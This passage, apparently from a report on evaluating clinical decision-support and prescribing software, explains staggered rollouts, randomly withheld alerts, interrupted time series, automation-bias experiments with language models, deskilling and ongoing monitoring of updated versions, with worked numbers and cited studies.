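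In July the last clinic, C, starts using the software, so no site without it remains. An analyst can still compare C, where errors fell by five points, with A and B, where they fell by two. The three-point difference equals the software's effect at C only if its effect at A and B is stable. Drift at the early sites can make the software look more effective at the late ones than it is. For example, if alert fatigue had weakened the effect at A and B from three points to two, errors there would have fallen by only one point between the last two periods, and the estimated effect at C would be four points instead of the true three.

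Staggering the introduction takes little extra effort if the group had to install the software in stages anyway. But three clinics are too few for a reliable estimate, since anything unusual at one of them could change the result. All sites need to run the same version, or the analyst will confuse the effect of an update with the effect of introducing the software. It is unethical to make sites wait for a warning already known to save lives, or to keep to the schedule after the early sites report harm.

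### Randomly withholding alerts

Even after every site has the software, a hospital can hide a random share of its low-risk alerts. Suppose it displays 1,000 duplicate-drug alerts and hides another 1,000. Doctors change 48% of the prescriptions with a displayed alert within 48 hours, and 38% of those with a hidden one. Judged from the log alone, 48% of the displayed alerts would appear to have succeeded, but displaying them led doctors to change only ten more prescriptions in every 100 (95% confidence interval about six to 14).

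It's usually better to randomise patients than individual alerts. Otherwise, a doctor who didn't see an alert on Monday might see the same one on Tuesday, and the difference between the groups would shrink.

Doctors who are used to alerts may also take the absence of one as reassurance. They might then miss duplicates they would have noticed before the hospital had the software. Randomised withholding measures the effect of displaying an alert to doctors who expect one, which may be larger than the benefit of introducing the software.

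Whether a trial can ethically hide an alert depends on what could happen to the patients affected. A hospital shouldn't withhold a warning about a serious allergy or daily methotrexate. It could reasonably withhold an alert that its clinicians would be willing to switch off altogether. Many hospitals have such alerts, like the warnings in Riyadh about warfarin tablets of different strengths.

For software that issues prescriptions itself, the equivalent is to send a random share of requests to a clinician who doesn't see the software's decision. In Utah, this would provide an error rate for ordinary renewals, which neither the state nor its critics had. Patients in the comparison group would receive usual care, so the ethical objection is weaker, though they might wait longer for their medicine.

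### Interrupted time series

Sometimes a hospital has already given the software to everyone on the same day. An interrupted time series compares the results with what the earlier trend would have predicted. A simple version is:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × A + β₃ × A × (t − T)

Y is the monthly rate, t is the month and T is the month the software started. A is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. β₀ sets the starting level, β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ is the sudden change when the software starts, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards.

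Suppose the share of prescriptions that follow a guideline rises by one point a month, from 60% in month 1 to 71% in month 12, with an average of 65.5%. Prescribers then start using the software, and the share averages 80.5% over the next six months. If the earlier trend had simply continued, the average for those six months would have been 74.5%, so only six points of the increase could be due to the software. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 15 points to it.

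Buising, Thursky and colleagues (2008), in *Improving antibiotic prescribing for adults with community acquired pneumonia*, checked whether antibiotics for pneumonia followed hospital recommendations at the Royal Melbourne Hospital in Australia. They did this for a baseline year, then while trained colleagues taught doctors one to one, and finally for six months after the hospital introduced rule-based software with the same guidance. They reported that the share of patients who received the recommended antibiotics rose from 61.9% in the baseline year to 68.7% during the teaching period and 89.7% after the software was introduced.

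The middle figure, 68.7%, is doubtful. The paper reports that the odds of recommended treatment were 2.58 times as high in the teaching period as in the baseline year, and 2.03 times as high in the software period as in the teaching period. Both ratios imply a rate of about 81% in the teaching period. If 81% is right, the rate rose by about nine points in the software period instead of 21.

In either case, prescribing was already improving before the software was introduced. Buising and colleagues projected the trend from the first two periods forward. Prescribing in the software period was better than projected, but the evidence was not strong. For the first month, when every patient received the recommended antibiotics, the p-value was 0.06. The rate then settled at around 90%, and they thought the novelty of the system had probably contributed to the high initial rate.

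The study had no control group, and staff received demonstrations of the software when it was introduced. Buising and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of the software from that of the demonstrations. A time series can rule out a steady existing trend as the explanation for a result, but not another change that happens at the same time.

The method is cheap because it can use existing records, and it doesn't withhold advice from anyone. It needs enough months of data from before the launch to estimate the trend, and the hospital has to keep its definitions the same throughout. The ethical risk comes from the launch, since a hospital that gives untested software to everyone at once exposes all its patients to any fault.

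### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias without risking harm to patients by planting errors in invented cases. The main recent experiments with language models mostly involve diagnosis, not live prescribing.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors that a language model made by itself, rather than planted ones. They asked 46 dermatology physicians questions about diagnosis, treatment and other matters. The physicians answered alone, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

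When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, citing a guideline could plausibly make a prescribing tool's mistakes more persuasive. Other kinds of explanation may not protect clinicians either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

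Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomised 44 physicians to receive either sound advice or advice with deliberate errors. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and about 70% of them chose to consult the model. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. This difference shows how much the errors harmed the physicians' reasoning, but not how often they followed wrong advice, because some never looked at it.

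*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports the experiment closest to prescribing, though it didn't use a language model. Physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 physicians in the analysis saw each result immediately, yet they generally trusted the AI's labels and struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

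Such a mistake could produce results that seem to confirm it. Suppose a physician treats 25 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others. On average, 18.5 patients in the first group will recover and 13.5 in the second, so the labels seem correct. The physician would have to compare only the treated patients to notice that 70% recovered in both groups. A busy doctor is unlikely to make that comparison, but a quality team could easily do so with a log.

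These experiments are probably only a rough guide to how doctors behave in a clinic. Doctors may take more care when a real patient could be harmed, or less when they have 30 more patients to see.

### Loss of unassisted skill

Clinicians who rely on software for a long time might also become worse at working without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* raises this concern and cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. That study was observational and looked at doctors who perform colonoscopies, not prescribers.

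Without random assignment, a decline in unassisted performance could have causes other than the AI. For instance, doctors might choose to work without AI for a different kind of patient, or their workload might grow over the same months. Finding abnormalities on a moving image is also a different skill from choosing a dose, which a clinician usually has time to check.

The Nairobi results suggest that clinicians can also learn from a tool. Those with AI Consult made fewer serious mistakes before the first warning appeared, but they knew that the tool would check their work and could still have become dependent on it. A better test would be to switch the tool to shadow mode for a randomly chosen week and compare its users' prescribing with that of clinicians who had never used it. The hospital would have to keep warnings about the most dangerous errors on during that week.

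### Testing later versions

A trial at launch tests one version of the software with one group of clinicians. The second Penda trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the paper describes its results as a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A newer model may be better on average but make new mistakes with a particular drug. Even if the software stays the same, its effect can change. In the first Penda study, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% to 12.7% within a few months as Penda changed how its clinicians used the tool. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also expect users to change their questions as they gain experience, and call this behavioural drift.

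Repeating a large trial after every update would be too slow and expensive. A hospital could instead run a small randomized comparison permanently. Suppose a dose recommender handles 10,000 routine decisions a month, and the hospital hides its advice for a random 5% of them. The next blood test is out of range for 20% of patients whose clinicians see the advice and 25% of those whose clinicians don't. After three months, the estimated benefit is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about three to seven.

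If an update makes the advice much less useful, the difference between the groups might shrink to one point. Another three months of data would give an interval from about −1 to 3, so the hospital would know that most of the benefit had gone. A control chart of blood results might also signal, but the cause could be sicker patients or a change in the laboratory's test. Those changes would affect both groups, so the difference would be much less likely to move.

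In this example, hiding the advice leaves about 25 more patients a month with a blood result out of range than if every clinician saw it. The hospital would need to decide in advance that this is acceptable, tell patients about the arrangement, and stop if the harm is greater than expected. Once the benefit is well established, hiding the advice may no longer be ethical.

When an update arrives, the hospital could randomise patients between the old and new versions, so that clinicians would still get advice for every patient. Re-running stored cases shows how the two versions' recommendations differ, and a trial would also show how clinicians respond and how patients fare. The vendor would have to keep the old version available during the trial, which hospitals could require in their contracts.

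Small comparisons of this kind cannot detect rare harms such as fatal overdoses, so the hospital would still need to run fixed safety checks and investigate the first case.
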